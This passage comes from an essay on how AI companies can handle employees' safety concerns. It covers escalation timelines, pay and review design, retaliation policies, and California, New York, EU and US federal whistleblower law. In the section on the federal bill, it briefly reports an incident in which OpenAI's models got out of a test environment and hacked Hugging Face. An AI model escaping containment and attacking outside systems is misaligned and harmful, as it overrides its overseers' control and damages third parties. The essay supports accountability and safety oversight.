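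If the same report arrived four days before the launch, the company should postpone the launch by default. The director should be able to keep the date only by signing a risk acceptance stating that the safety test is invalid. The NRC had a similar exception in 2018, when a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign a disputed document before the evaluation of the non-concurrence was finished. Harrison recommended that the manager first coordinate with the director of the office running the programme. An AI company should also require a second signature from someone with no responsibility for the launch date, because otherwise the date will often be used as the compelling reason. If the company's safety framework requires the test, the product director should not be able to waive it.

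The director then decides and records the decision. One page is enough to set out the concern in wording the sender agreed to, what the reviewer checked and found, who decided, why, and on what conditions. Holding directors accountable for accepted risks in their performance reviews is a separate question, but it would require this record.

The data scientist should receive the page the same day, without any passages that must stay confidential, along with an offer to discuss it with the director. OpenAI warns its staff that not every safety concern will end to their complete satisfaction. That is honest, and it makes the reasons for a decision more important. Harrison pointed out that a bad experience can deter both the dissenter and colleagues who hear about it from raising the next concern.

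Finally, the data scientist has two days to appeal to someone who is senior to the director and took no part in the decision. An appeal should identify a factual error, missing information or a conflict of interest, and the senior person has five days to answer it. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators' findings go first to a senior employee who is formally accountable for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the concerns are serious or unresolved, and to a government body if those fail. An ordinary product concern seldom needs to go that far, but a critical concern should go to the board committee at once.

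In the running example, the calendar looks like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The report arrives on Monday |
| 1 | The compliance officer acknowledges it, rates it high with a technical colleague and tells the director that the 0.4% is in doubt. The head of compliance holds final approval |
| 2 | A testing specialist from another product starts the review |
| 8 | The specialist reports 90 harmful answers to 5,000 new prompts, a rate of 1.8% |
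| 10 | The director decides, records the reasons and answers the data scientist |
| 12 | The time for an appeal ends |
| 17 | The answer to any appeal is due |
| 21 | The assistant launches, if the decision allows it |

With 5,000 prompts, the plausible range narrows to about 1.5% to 2.2%. At 1.8%, a full launch would produce about 9,000 harmful answers a week. The director might open the assistant to 5% of users while the team builds a better filter, which would produce about 450 a week. Someone else might find 450 too many, but the person with authority over the risk would have made the decision knowing the right number, nearly three weeks before any answer was due under the misconduct timetable.

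### False alarms, repeats and rejected concerns

The review could also have gone against the data scientist. Suppose the specialist finds that the data scientist's 1,000 fresh prompts were much more provocative than anything ordinary users type, and that the assistant gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of new prompts that resemble real conversations. In that case, the director is right to keep the launch date.

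The data scientist was still right to report. The old test was contaminated, and until somebody ran a clean one, nobody had good reason to believe the 0.4%. The answer should say so, explain why the two sets of prompts gave different results, and name the evidence that would reopen the case. The director should also thank the data scientist in front of the team, because colleagues who see only that the launch went ahead may think the report was a mistake.

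Holds delay launches even when the concern is a false alarm. Suppose four in five holds turn out to be unnecessary and each delays a launch by three days. The company then loses 15 days of launch time for each flaw it catches. If a flaw like the contaminated test would otherwise go unnoticed for four weeks, each catch prevents roughly 34,000 harmful answers beyond what the director had agreed to. Many companies would accept the delay to prevent that harm, but few would accept it for a flaw that merely makes answers clumsy, so medium and low concerns should not trigger a hold. A company where almost every concern proves correct has a different problem, because its staff are probably waiting for proof before they speak.

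Repeated reports need a quick process. The NRC doesn't accept an issue that it has already considered through the programme unless there is significant new information. Harrison had proposed a softer rule that let the decision-maker settle a repeat without a panel if it contained nothing new and the earlier review was thorough. The dissenter could still appeal. Harrison's rule is better for an AI company because models change every few weeks, and a concern that was wrong about one version may be right about the next. Someone other than the original decision-maker should judge whether the earlier review was thorough.

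When two people report a problem with the same test after seeing the same results, the second report is weak evidence of a second flaw. It does suggest that the team never received the answer to the first report or wasn't convinced by it. If the second person also reports that another safety test drew its prompts from the same contaminated source, that is new information and needs its own review.

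A dissenter who loses an appeal at the NRC must still carry out the work that follows from the decision. That is fair for most technical disputes, since a team can't function if people refuse to work whenever they lose an argument. OpenAI protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but going ahead after properly reviewing a safety concern isn't misconduct. The company can reasonably expect the data scientist to help launch the assistant. It should not require them to sign a safety statement containing a number they believe is wrong, and it should keep their objection in the launch record.

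## Designing performance reviews and pay around risk acceptance

Some months after a company launches an AI system despite a data scientist's objection, it sets ratings, bonuses and promotions for both the data scientist and the director who accepted the risk. Colleagues notice who does well and remember it before the next launch.

In performance reviews, a company can rate people on launches, meaning how many products they shipped and whether they met the deadlines. This unintentionally rewards letting risks pass, because a launch counts the same whether the team fixed a known flaw or ignored it, and ignoring it is quicker. Alternatively, the company can rate risk owners on the risks they accepted, by asking whether they had the right facts, whether they kept to the conditions they set, and how the product behaved afterwards.

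Suppose the hypothetical company has two product directors. Each has a chat assistant that gives harmful answers to 1.8% of prompts, and a contaminated test that measured the rate at only 0.4%. The careful director orders a fresh test, opens the assistant to 5% of users, signs a page predicting about 450 harmful answers a week, and launches to everyone six weeks late. The hasty director never asks where the 0.4% came from and launches to everyone on time, which produces about 9,000 harmful answers a week. If the company rates directors on their launches, the hasty director gets the bigger bonus. Even if it rates them on the risks they accept, it will see the difference only when somebody measures the failure rate after launch, because few users complain.

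### Why a launch bonus crowds out checking

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a mathematical model to explain why a bonus for one task can damage another. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead them to neglect curiosity and good writing because the tests don't measure those. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her classes answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating. An AI team that trains a model on its own safety test also gets an inflated score, though usually by accident.

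In a two-task version of the model, a data scientist spends t₁ hours on launch work and t₂ hours looking for flaws. The company can't see the hours. It sees only a result for each task, x₁ and x₂, which equals the hours plus luck, and it pays

w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is the salary and α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates. The effort costs the data scientist C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total hours. They add hours to a task until the bonus for one more hour no longer covers the cost of that hour, written C′. An extra hour costs the same on either task, so a person who responds to bonuses will do both only if

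α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂).

Launches are easy to count, but undiscovered flaws leave no record, so in practice α₂ is close to zero. Any launch bonus then leads data scientists to spend all their time on launch work. If the company needs both kinds of work, its best remaining option is to set α₁ to zero as well and pay a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a salary still do a reasonable amount of work and don't mind how they divide it between tasks.

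Bonuses also expose people to luck. If the luck in the two results is independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², a person with risk aversion r needs extra pay of ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²) to accept bonus rates α₁ and α₂. If the company's measure of checking is very noisy, σ₂² is large and matching the two bonus rates is expensive. The company can keep them matched at lower expense only by reducing both, so the launch bonus should be weaker when checking is harder to measure.

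Suppose a salaried data scientist works 40 hours a week and spends eight of them on checking. After the company introduces a launch bonus, the data scientist works 44 hours a week, all on launch work. Measured output rises by 37.5%, from 32 hours' worth to 44, and anyone who looks only at that measure will call the bonus a success, even though the checking has stopped.

Real data scientists are less extreme than this. Many check their work out of professional pride or concern for users, so a bonus probably shifts only some of their attention.

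Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how to divide tasks between two people. Each task should be one person's responsibility, with the easily measured tasks going to one person and the rest to the other. The first person can then earn a strong bonus without neglecting work that is harder to measure. An AI company could therefore pay bonuses to engineers who make the assistant respond faster and a plain salary to the people who test it for harm. Full separation has a drawback, because someone who knows both the training data and the test is more likely to notice that they overlap.

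An employer who can't measure careful work can also restrict whatever competes with it. The power to hold a launch does this, because a team saves no time by skipping a check that the launch has to wait for.

### Evidence from banks

Loan officers, like product directors, approve things whose harm may appear months later. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a large US bank that in 2005 moved about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on dollar volume, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on the speed of decisions. The bank chose the officers by which of two old personnel systems held their records. The assignment wasn't random, but the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar loans the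 year before.

Officers on the bonus made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. The scheme was meant to attract more or better applicants, but it did neither. Officers approved more of the people who were applying anyway, and the default rate rose by 24%. In the raw figures, 5.2% of the bonus group's loans were at least 90 days overdue within a year, compared with 4.2% of the others.

The bank had tried to prevent a rise in defaults by withholding the bonus from officers if a later review found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. The rule did not stop the rise, because the bad loans looked fine on paper and the borrowers' credit scores were no worse than before. Salaried officers also used their own risk rating of each applicant, which reflected what they learned in interviews (Agarwal and Ben-David call this soft information). Officers on the bonus gave this rating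 about a third as much weight, and even that much could have been due to chance.

A launch bonus that depends on passing safety tests would have the same weakness, because a model can pass a contaminated test just as easily as a loan file with a good credit score can get approved. The testers who felt that OpenAI's GPT-4o update was slightly off were offering soft information, which a reviewer with a bonus at stake has a reason to leave out.

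The bank's risk managers checked the pilot every month. In early 2006 they told senior management that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank put everyone back on a fixed salary. The study covers one division for one year, but it shows why somebody outside the bonus scheme should watch the results.

Paying for results can work better than paying for volume. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) had loan officers in India assess applications under different pay schemes. Pay for volume led officers to approve more loans, and loan quality fell. Pay that rewarded repaid loans and penalised defaults led them to examine applications more carefully and lend more profitably. This effect weakened when officers had to wait for their pay or couldn't lose their own money.

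The effect of waiting is awkward for AI companies because they may need months to learn how much harm a product does. Paying the bonus after checks at 30 and 90 days is a reasonable compromise, although the checks would miss slower harms, such as users coming to depend on the assistant.

After the 2008 financial crisis, US banking regulators asked banks to adjust bonuses for risk. Their 2010 guidance listed four methods: reducing an award according to how much risk the employee took, deferring part of the payment, measuring performance over a longer period, and making pay less sensitive to short-term results.

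An AI company that reduced directors' awards for risk would have to get the failure rate from someone other than the director receiving the award. Suppose it gives each director a $100,000 launch bonus and deducts $10 for every harmful answer expected in the first week. The careful director loses $4,500. The hasty director would lose $90,000 at the true rate of 1.8%, but only $20,000 at the 0.4% in the launch document, and so would keep an extra $70,000 by not asking about the test.

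### Pressure without a bonus

Dropping the launch bonus won't help much if managers still punish people for missing the date. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), published by the bank's independent directors after their lawyers conducted 100 interviews, examined why staff sold customers accounts they didn't need and opened some without permission. Staff who broke the rules blamed pressure to meet sales goals more often than they blamed bonuses. In the worst areas, senior bankers called subordinates several times a day to check on sales. Many employees believed that missing a goal could end their job or hold back their career, and sometimes it did. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations, and its leaders went on blaming individuals instead of the goals.

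The bank could have spotted the problem earlier from the share of new accounts that customers put money into, which fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% by 2012. Unfunded accounts are often ones the customer didn't want. The share rose above 95% by 2016 as the bank raised its goals more slowly and watched sales practices more closely. The equivalent for an AI product is the failure rate after launch, compared with the rate in the launch document.

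Some regional leaders had told senior managers that the goals were unrealistic. After the scandal, the board dismissed five senior executives of the retail bank and imposed pay cuts and clawbacks of more than $180 million on senior leaders. It gave credit to leaders who had made reasonable efforts to challenge the goals. The board was right to credit them, but staff needed to see this years earlier, when their managers were praising the top sellers. The directors were judging events they had been responsible for overseeing, so their finding that managers kept the board uninformed deserves more caution than their account of the pressure on staff.

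### Rewards for few incidents

Some companies try to reward safety directly by paying staff when there are few incidents. In a 2010 survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits public programmes for the US Congress, 25% of manufacturers had a safety incentive programme. According to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), 22% of manufacturers had a rate-based programme, which rewards low numbers of reported injuries, and 14% had a behaviour-based one, which rewards safe conduct. At least 11% must have had both.

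GAO's *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) examined whether safety incentive programmes discourage workers from reporting injuries. Several experts thought that rate-based programmes could. According to Claims Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (2012), they expected this to happen when an injury is minor or easy to hide and the reward is fairly large.

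GAO found little definitive research on whether rewarding low injury counts discourages workers from reporting injuries. Downs and Conn, lawyers who write from the employers' side, objected that GAO had relied almost entirely on anecdotes from interviews, and that only two studies had tested the effect on reporting. GAO's own finding supports their objection. The concern is still persuasive, because workers can earn a reward for few reported injuries either by getting hurt less or by reporting less.

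The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has acted on that reasoning. Several of its cooperative programmes exempt exemplary employers from routine inspections, and GAO notes that one of them bars rate-based rewards. In March 2012 OSHA warned its inspectors that employers' programmes that discourage reporting may break its rule against retaliation. It softened its position in 2018, allowing rate-based rewards if employers also take steps to keep people reporting, such as rewarding those who point out hazards.

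In a small team, the pressure not to report would come from colleagues. Suppose each of the nine people in the invented team earns $2,000 for every quarter in which nobody reports a harmful incident. Anyone who reports one costs the other eight a total of $16,000, and they will probably work out who did it. A company can still count incidents to spot trends, but before it ties pay to the count, it needs a second count that doesn't rely on the team's own reports, such as one from another team that grades a random sample of conversations every week. A launch rule of "no open safety issues" has the same flaw, because a manager can satisfy it by closing the issues without fixing them.

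### Microsoft's security goal

Microsoft has tried putting a safety-related goal into everyone's review. In 2023 a Chinese hacking group broke into the mailboxes of senior US officials through a Microsoft email service, and in April 2024 a US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate. That August, Microsoft made security a "core priority" for all employees. GeekWire published the memo, in which Kathleen Hogan, then the company's head of personnel, also told staff to "speak up". The goal has a common part and an optional part that employees write for their own role. They discuss their progress with their manager in reviews, usually two or three times a year. Reviews affect bonuses, but Microsoft did not specify how much the new goal would count.

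According to Microsoft (2025), every employee had such a goal by December 2024, and the company had tied leaders' pay to specific security measures. It credits this with measurable improvements, especially in keeping passwords and access keys out of its code. That fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because stray passwords in a code repository are easier to count than engineers' decisions to question a release.

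Microsoft's published figures don't show whether engineers raise more doubts. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that more than 99% of full-time employees completed mandatory training. Microsoft also reports that engineers' sentiment about security has risen nine points since February 2024. LatestLY's *Microsoft HR Chief Amy Coleman Promises Greater Transparency Amid Employee Concerns* describes a staff survey in which 88% gave favourable answers about prioritising security, but people can give such an answer and still keep quiet about a flaw in their own product. Microsoft also appointed deputy security chiefs and tightened its technical controls over the same period, so nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the reviews.

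*Securing our future* also mentions a central register of risks. If each entry names the person who accepted the risk, the company can rate risk owners on their decisions. A goal in every employee's review doesn't make this possible, because it is the same for the engineer who finds a flaw and the executive who accepts the risk.

Other changes to pay can discourage staff from raising risks. Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model* reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud division has announced extra stock for staff with the highest ratings and formal discussions with managers for those who fall short. An engineer whose warning delays a release now has more to lose if their manager sees the delay but not the reason for it.

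### What speaking up costs the data scientist

Suppose the data scientist thinks that reporting the contaminated test has a 10% chance of changing the launch decision, and would give up $50,000 in pay to stop the flawed assistant from reaching users. They also see a 30% chance that their manager will rate them lower, which would cost them $40,000 in bonus, stock and delayed promotion. For them, speaking up has an expected benefit of $5,000 (10% of $50,000) and an expected cost of $12,000 (30% of $40,000).

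| What the data scientist expects | Gain | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of changing the decision, 30% chance of a lower rating | $5,000 | $12,000 | –$7,000 |
| Chance of changing the decision rises to 50% | $25,000 | $12,000 | +$13,000 |
| Chance of a lower rating falls to 5% | $5,000 | $2,000 | +$3,000 |
| 20% chance of changing the decision, 15% chance of a lower rating | $10,000 | $6,000 | +$4,000 |

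Speaking up becomes worthwhile if the chance of changing the decision rises above 24% or the chance of a lower rating falls below 12.5%, with the other unchanged. Smaller improvements in both are also enough, as the last row shows, and may be easier to achieve. Fast, written answers to concerns raise the chance of changing the decision, and the rules for reviews reduce the chance of a lower rating.

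The example shows that bigger rewards for top ratings make silence more attractive. If a lower rating cost $60,000 instead of $40,000, the expected cost would rise to $18,000, and speaking up would need a 36% chance of success to be worthwhile. The dollar values are invented, the percentages are only what the data scientist believes, and few people do this calculation on paper.

A data scientist has less reason to report a result when six people have seen it. Each can hope that one of the others will take the $12,000 risk, and if someone else is certain to report it, the data scientist's own report changes nothing.

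### When a low rating is retaliation

A low rating is a milder punishment than dismissal or the loss of company shares, but it is harder to see. Managers have to rate everybody, and ratings depend partly on judgement, so a hostile manager needs no special excuse to give a low one.

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action against a person for using their rights under its policy, such as demotion or reduced responsibilities. It says retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". Anthropic's anti-retaliation policy, which covers reports about its safety framework, gives examples of retaliation that include blocking someone's career and falsely claiming that they perform poorly.

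A good argument for OpenAI's exception is that without it, an employee who expects a poor review could raise a concern and then call any criticism retaliation. Managers would stop giving honest feedback to people who had spoken up, and colleagues would start to see concerns as a tactic. The argument for Anthropic's wording is that it describes what a vindictive manager would do, so an employee can recognise their own situation in it, and an investigator can't close the complaint just because the manager calls it a performance matter.

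Both have weaknesses. In OpenAI's sentence, "honest" clearly describes the feedback, but a reader could think the sentence exempts all performance management, even a dishonest rating. The rest of the definition depends on why the manager acted, so a rating the manager lowered because of a concern should still count, and OpenAI should say so. Anthropic's examples depend on the claim being false, which is hard to prove. A manager can write that the data scientist "needs to communicate more constructively", which is true of many people, and give it far more weight than it deserves. The policy is also probably too narrow to protect someone who reported the contaminated test.

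A company could specify that honest performance management is not retaliation, but that it is retaliation to lower a rating, hold back a promotion or exaggerate someone's faults because they raised a concern. The company would still need a way to find out why a rating fell.

OpenAI follows up on retaliation 30 to 45 days after some misconduct cases close, which would often be before the employee's next review. If reviews are every six months, only about a quarter of people will have had one by day 45. A second follow-up after that review would catch more retaliation, and people who raised safety concerns should get it as well.

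### Rules for reviews, and how people will get round them

A risk owner should not rate anyone who questioned their decision. In the invented company, the product director is several levels above the data scientist and wouldn't write the review, but every manager in between depends on the director for their own rating. A senior data scientist outside the product could write it instead, after asking colleagues about the person's work. This reviewer would know less about the person's daily work, and the director could still influence the rating by calling the data scientist difficult in the meeting where managers compare ratings. The company should accept comments from the risk owner only in writing, with examples, and let the data scientist read them.

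When anyone's rating falls, a person outside their management chain should check it before it takes effect. The checker compares it with earlier ratings and with teammates' results. If the person raised a concern in the past year, the checker also asks for evidence of poor work from before the concern. Checking every rating that falls protects people who reported anonymously, and it avoids revealing who reported, as checking only those who raised concerns would. Only the checker should see the list of concerns. If ratings fall for 15% of 120 staff each year, the 18 checks would take 36 hours at two hours each.

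A manager can evade the check by holding the data scientist's rating steady while everyone else's rises, giving them dull projects, or waiting until the year is over. The checker should also look at promotions and project assignments. Employees can game the check by raising a trivial concern just before a review they expect to go badly, but this helps them little if the manager recorded their performance problems when they happened.

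Checking many ratings together also reveals patterns that no single case would show. Suppose 30 people raise concerns in a year and ratings fall for 15% of all staff. Four or five of the 30 would normally get a lower rating. If ten do, even with a plausible explanation from every manager, chance alone would produce a result that bad only about 1% of the time.

People who find a flaw early should get credit for it in their review, even if the flaw turns out to be smaller than they thought. The data scientist would deserve the same credit if a clean test had put the rate at 0.5%. A manager who passes the finding on in full also deserves credit, because pay tied to launches gives each manager in the chain a reason to soften it.

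Paying a fixed sum for each report would be a mistake. At $10,000 a report, the data scientist's balance would go from minus $7,000 to plus $3,000, but so would that of someone with a worthless complaint. People would split one finding into three, and an engineer might let a flaw through to find it later. A paragraph in the yearly review, written by whoever handled the concern, is harder to exploit. It should also cover prevention, because an engineer who builds a filter that keeps test prompts out of the training data will never have a finding to show. People who reported anonymously can't get credit without giving their name, so the case handler should let them claim it later.

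Each accepted risk also needs the signature of one named person, because if six people sign, each can assume that another one read the test report. Once a year, whoever rates the director should compare a sample of the signed pages with what happened. The careful director predicted 450 harmful answers a week. Suppose there were 500, and the promised filter took six weeks instead of four, but the director kept the assistant at 5% of users until the filter was ready. The director deserves a good rating, although the results were worse than predicted.

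Results alone are a poor guide to the quality of a director's decisions to accept risk because serious harm is rare. If a director accepts ten risks in a year, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious incident, there is an 82% chance of no serious incident, whether the decisions were sensible or reckless. The rater has to judge the decisions by what the director knew and asked at the time.

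Directors can avoid signing for a risk in their own name by having a deputy sign, or by splitting one large risk into small ones that need no senior approval. The company can prevent both by deciding in advance who may accept which level of risk and by adding related risks together. A director may also move to another job before the results arrive, so their next review should include the pages they signed, and the company should hold back part of their bonus until the 90-day check.

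A director who avoids finding out about risks is harder to deal with. A review that covers only what the director knew rewards the hasty director for never asking about the 0.4%. One answer is to treat any concern that a manager below the director received in writing as something the director should have known. This is harsh on directors whose managers hide things, but a director who can lose part of a bonus over a warning that stopped two levels down has a reason to find out why it stopped there.

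## Protecting people who raise concerns: contracts, law and dismissals

A company that checks its ratings carefully can still dismiss someone for raising a concern. The data scientist's protection then depends on their contract, the law, and how the company decides whom to dismiss. California, where most of the frontier developers are based, protects employees who report lawbreaking much better than those who report a danger that breaks no law.

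### What employees sign

A contract can silence people even after they leave a company. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was leaving OpenAI in 2024, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity (company shares he had already earned) unless he signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. He refused (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). William Saunders, who also left OpenAI that year, told a US Senate hearing that the agreement barred people from revealing that they had signed it, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Those who stayed could therefore not find out why a former colleague had gone quiet.

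After press coverage, OpenAI backed down in May 2024, telling former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and releasing most of them from the promise. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules already forbade companies to obstruct reports to the agency, but a junior employee reading such a clause would probably have believed it was binding.

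In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not cover many of the risks they feared, because the laws protect reports of lawbreaking and those risks were still legal. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. In a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

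Companies have met the request for anonymous reporting better than the others, at least for internal reports. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a promise to tolerate public disclosure. Under such a promise, an employee alone would decide when the other processes had failed, and the company could not take back any secrets the employee published.

A junior data scientist has less equity than Kokotajlo but can less easily afford to lose it. Suppose the one in the invented team joined two years ago with $200,000 in shares that vest evenly over four years. Even without a special clause, dismissal would cost them the unvested $100,000. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one would put the other $100,000 at risk too, and the San Francisco Public Press notes that California's new AI law doesn't mention such clawbacks. It is worth asking to see the exit agreement before accepting a job.

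Confidentiality agreements have limits. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The exception doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety researchers, or reports of dangers that break no law.

### California's two laws

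Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers in every industry to retaliate against an employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law. The employee can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, such as their line manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out two gaps that matter at AI companies. The section doesn't cover contractors, who often do the adversarial testing, or dangers that are legal.

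SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI that month, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to exceed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI also exceeded the revenue threshold.

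Any employee may now report a breach of SB 53. Examples include a false public statement about catastrophic risk, a developer's failure to report a serious incident to the state, and a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Allowing employees to report that last failure closes a gap identified in the 2025 report to California's governor.

Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or loss.

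The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The employee can report the danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

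Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel where covered employees can report such dangers or breaches of SB 53. They must give each person who reports a monthly update, and tell the board every quarter about the reports and the company's responses.

An employee may use the channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. Someone who reports a sincere hunch, and whose name then leaks, might have used the channel properly and still have no claim under the law if the company punishes them. Staff can reduce this risk by writing down what they saw that worried them.

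The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, about what a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes. Employee lawsuits may deter companies more, but lawyers disagree on what an employee who wins could get. The Institute for Law & AI expects damages and court orders to be available. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long, expensive litigation.

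### New York, Europe and the federal bill

New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A danger to one person can be enough. The state's AI safety statute, the RAISE Act, relies on this older law, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as relatives who might face retaliation. Firms with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to a public authority. Staff cannot sign these rights away, even in an exit agreement.

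The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. The European Commission opened an online tool for anonymous reports about the Act in November 2025. For the roughly eight months in between, the directive protected people who reported a breach only if it also fell under an area the directive already covered, such as product safety. The directive works through each country's national law. A data scientist in a developer's Dublin or Munich office can use it, but one in San Francisco probably can't use it against an American employer.

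The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Both proposals were still pending when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August. They would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, inside or outside the company, and would bar contracts that force disputes over these protections into private arbitration. The amendment would also cover contractors.

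Sayidali and colleagues apply current law to an actual event. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them. The federal law that uses the "substantial and specific" standard covers only government employees. The example is fair, though Koch, one of the three writers, campaigns for stronger laws.

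### Whether the law covers the data scientist

The table assumes that the invented company is a large frontier developer and that the data scientist has reported internally that the 0.4% figure is wrong. The company may not be a frontier developer, because a firm can build a chat assistant on a model that somebody else trained.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Does it cover the contaminated test? |
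|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected breaches of law | Only if using the 0.4% would break a law |
| SB 53, dangers | Covered employees of frontier developers | Danger from a catastrophic risk | No, unless the answers could contribute to a catastrophe |
| SB 53, breaches | All employees of frontier developers | Breaches of SB 53 | Only if the safety framework requires the test, or the company has made false claims about catastrophic risk |
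| New York's general law | Employees and contractors working in New York | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers | Possibly, if the answers could seriously hurt someone |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Workers, contractors and others in the EU | Breaches of EU law | Only if the false figure breaches a duty under EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | AI staff | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers | Not yet. If it passes, much as in New York |

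In California, the data scientist has stronger legal protection when managers behave worse. If a manager tells customers that the assistant fails 0.4% of the time, knowing this is false, the data scientist could reasonably believe that the company is deceiving consumers, and section 1102.5 would then protect the report. If nobody has lied and a slow manager just hasn't acted on the new result, the company has probably broken no law yet. Most concerns start this way, when a warning is most useful.

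The wording of the report therefore matters. "The safety test was contaminated" describes only a technical problem. Adding "and I believe that giving customers the 0.4% figure would mislead them" also explains why the sender thinks the law is relevant. The addition has no drawback if the sender believes it.

### The dispute over SB 53's narrow definition

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a version that covered reports of a "critical risk" and was not limited to staff with safety duties. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protection to "covered employees", who have such duties. The San Francisco Public Press asked who had made the changes, but the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, and his staff did not answer.

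Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the outcome. He argued that if too many people could claim protection, more would use it unfairly against companies, which also had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Wiener called the law a "very bold new step" because it protects some reports of practices that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI adds that people whose job is to assess these risks are likely to send better-informed reports.

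The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, backed an early draft but found the narrower definition concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which it found protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard.

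Some of this criticism overstates the law's limits. SB 53 requires a covered employee to have reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof, and a catastrophic risk is by definition one that hasn't happened yet. The Public Press nonetheless concluded that the law protects people only after harm has occurred, or if they accurately predict a catastrophe. The high threshold is harder to defend, because this part of the law doesn't protect a covered employee who foresees 49 deaths, or hundreds of deaths in separate incidents.

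Gandhi's worry about trade secrets is a better reason to limit who can receive reports than to limit who can make them. SB 53 already limits recipients to officials and people inside the company, so a wider definition of who is covered would bring in more reports, including some poor ones, but would not send them to competitors. The narrow definition can miss people like the one who found the contaminated test, who was checking data and had no formal duty to assess catastrophes.

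Nobody yet knows how narrow the definition is. A court might include information security staff, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or it might include only the team that deals with catastrophic risks. A junior employee can't wait for a ruling, but a company can settle the matter for its own staff by promising in its contracts to treat everyone who builds or tests models, including contractors, as covered.

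A protected report may still achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a risk involves no violation of the law.

### The October 2026 dismissals

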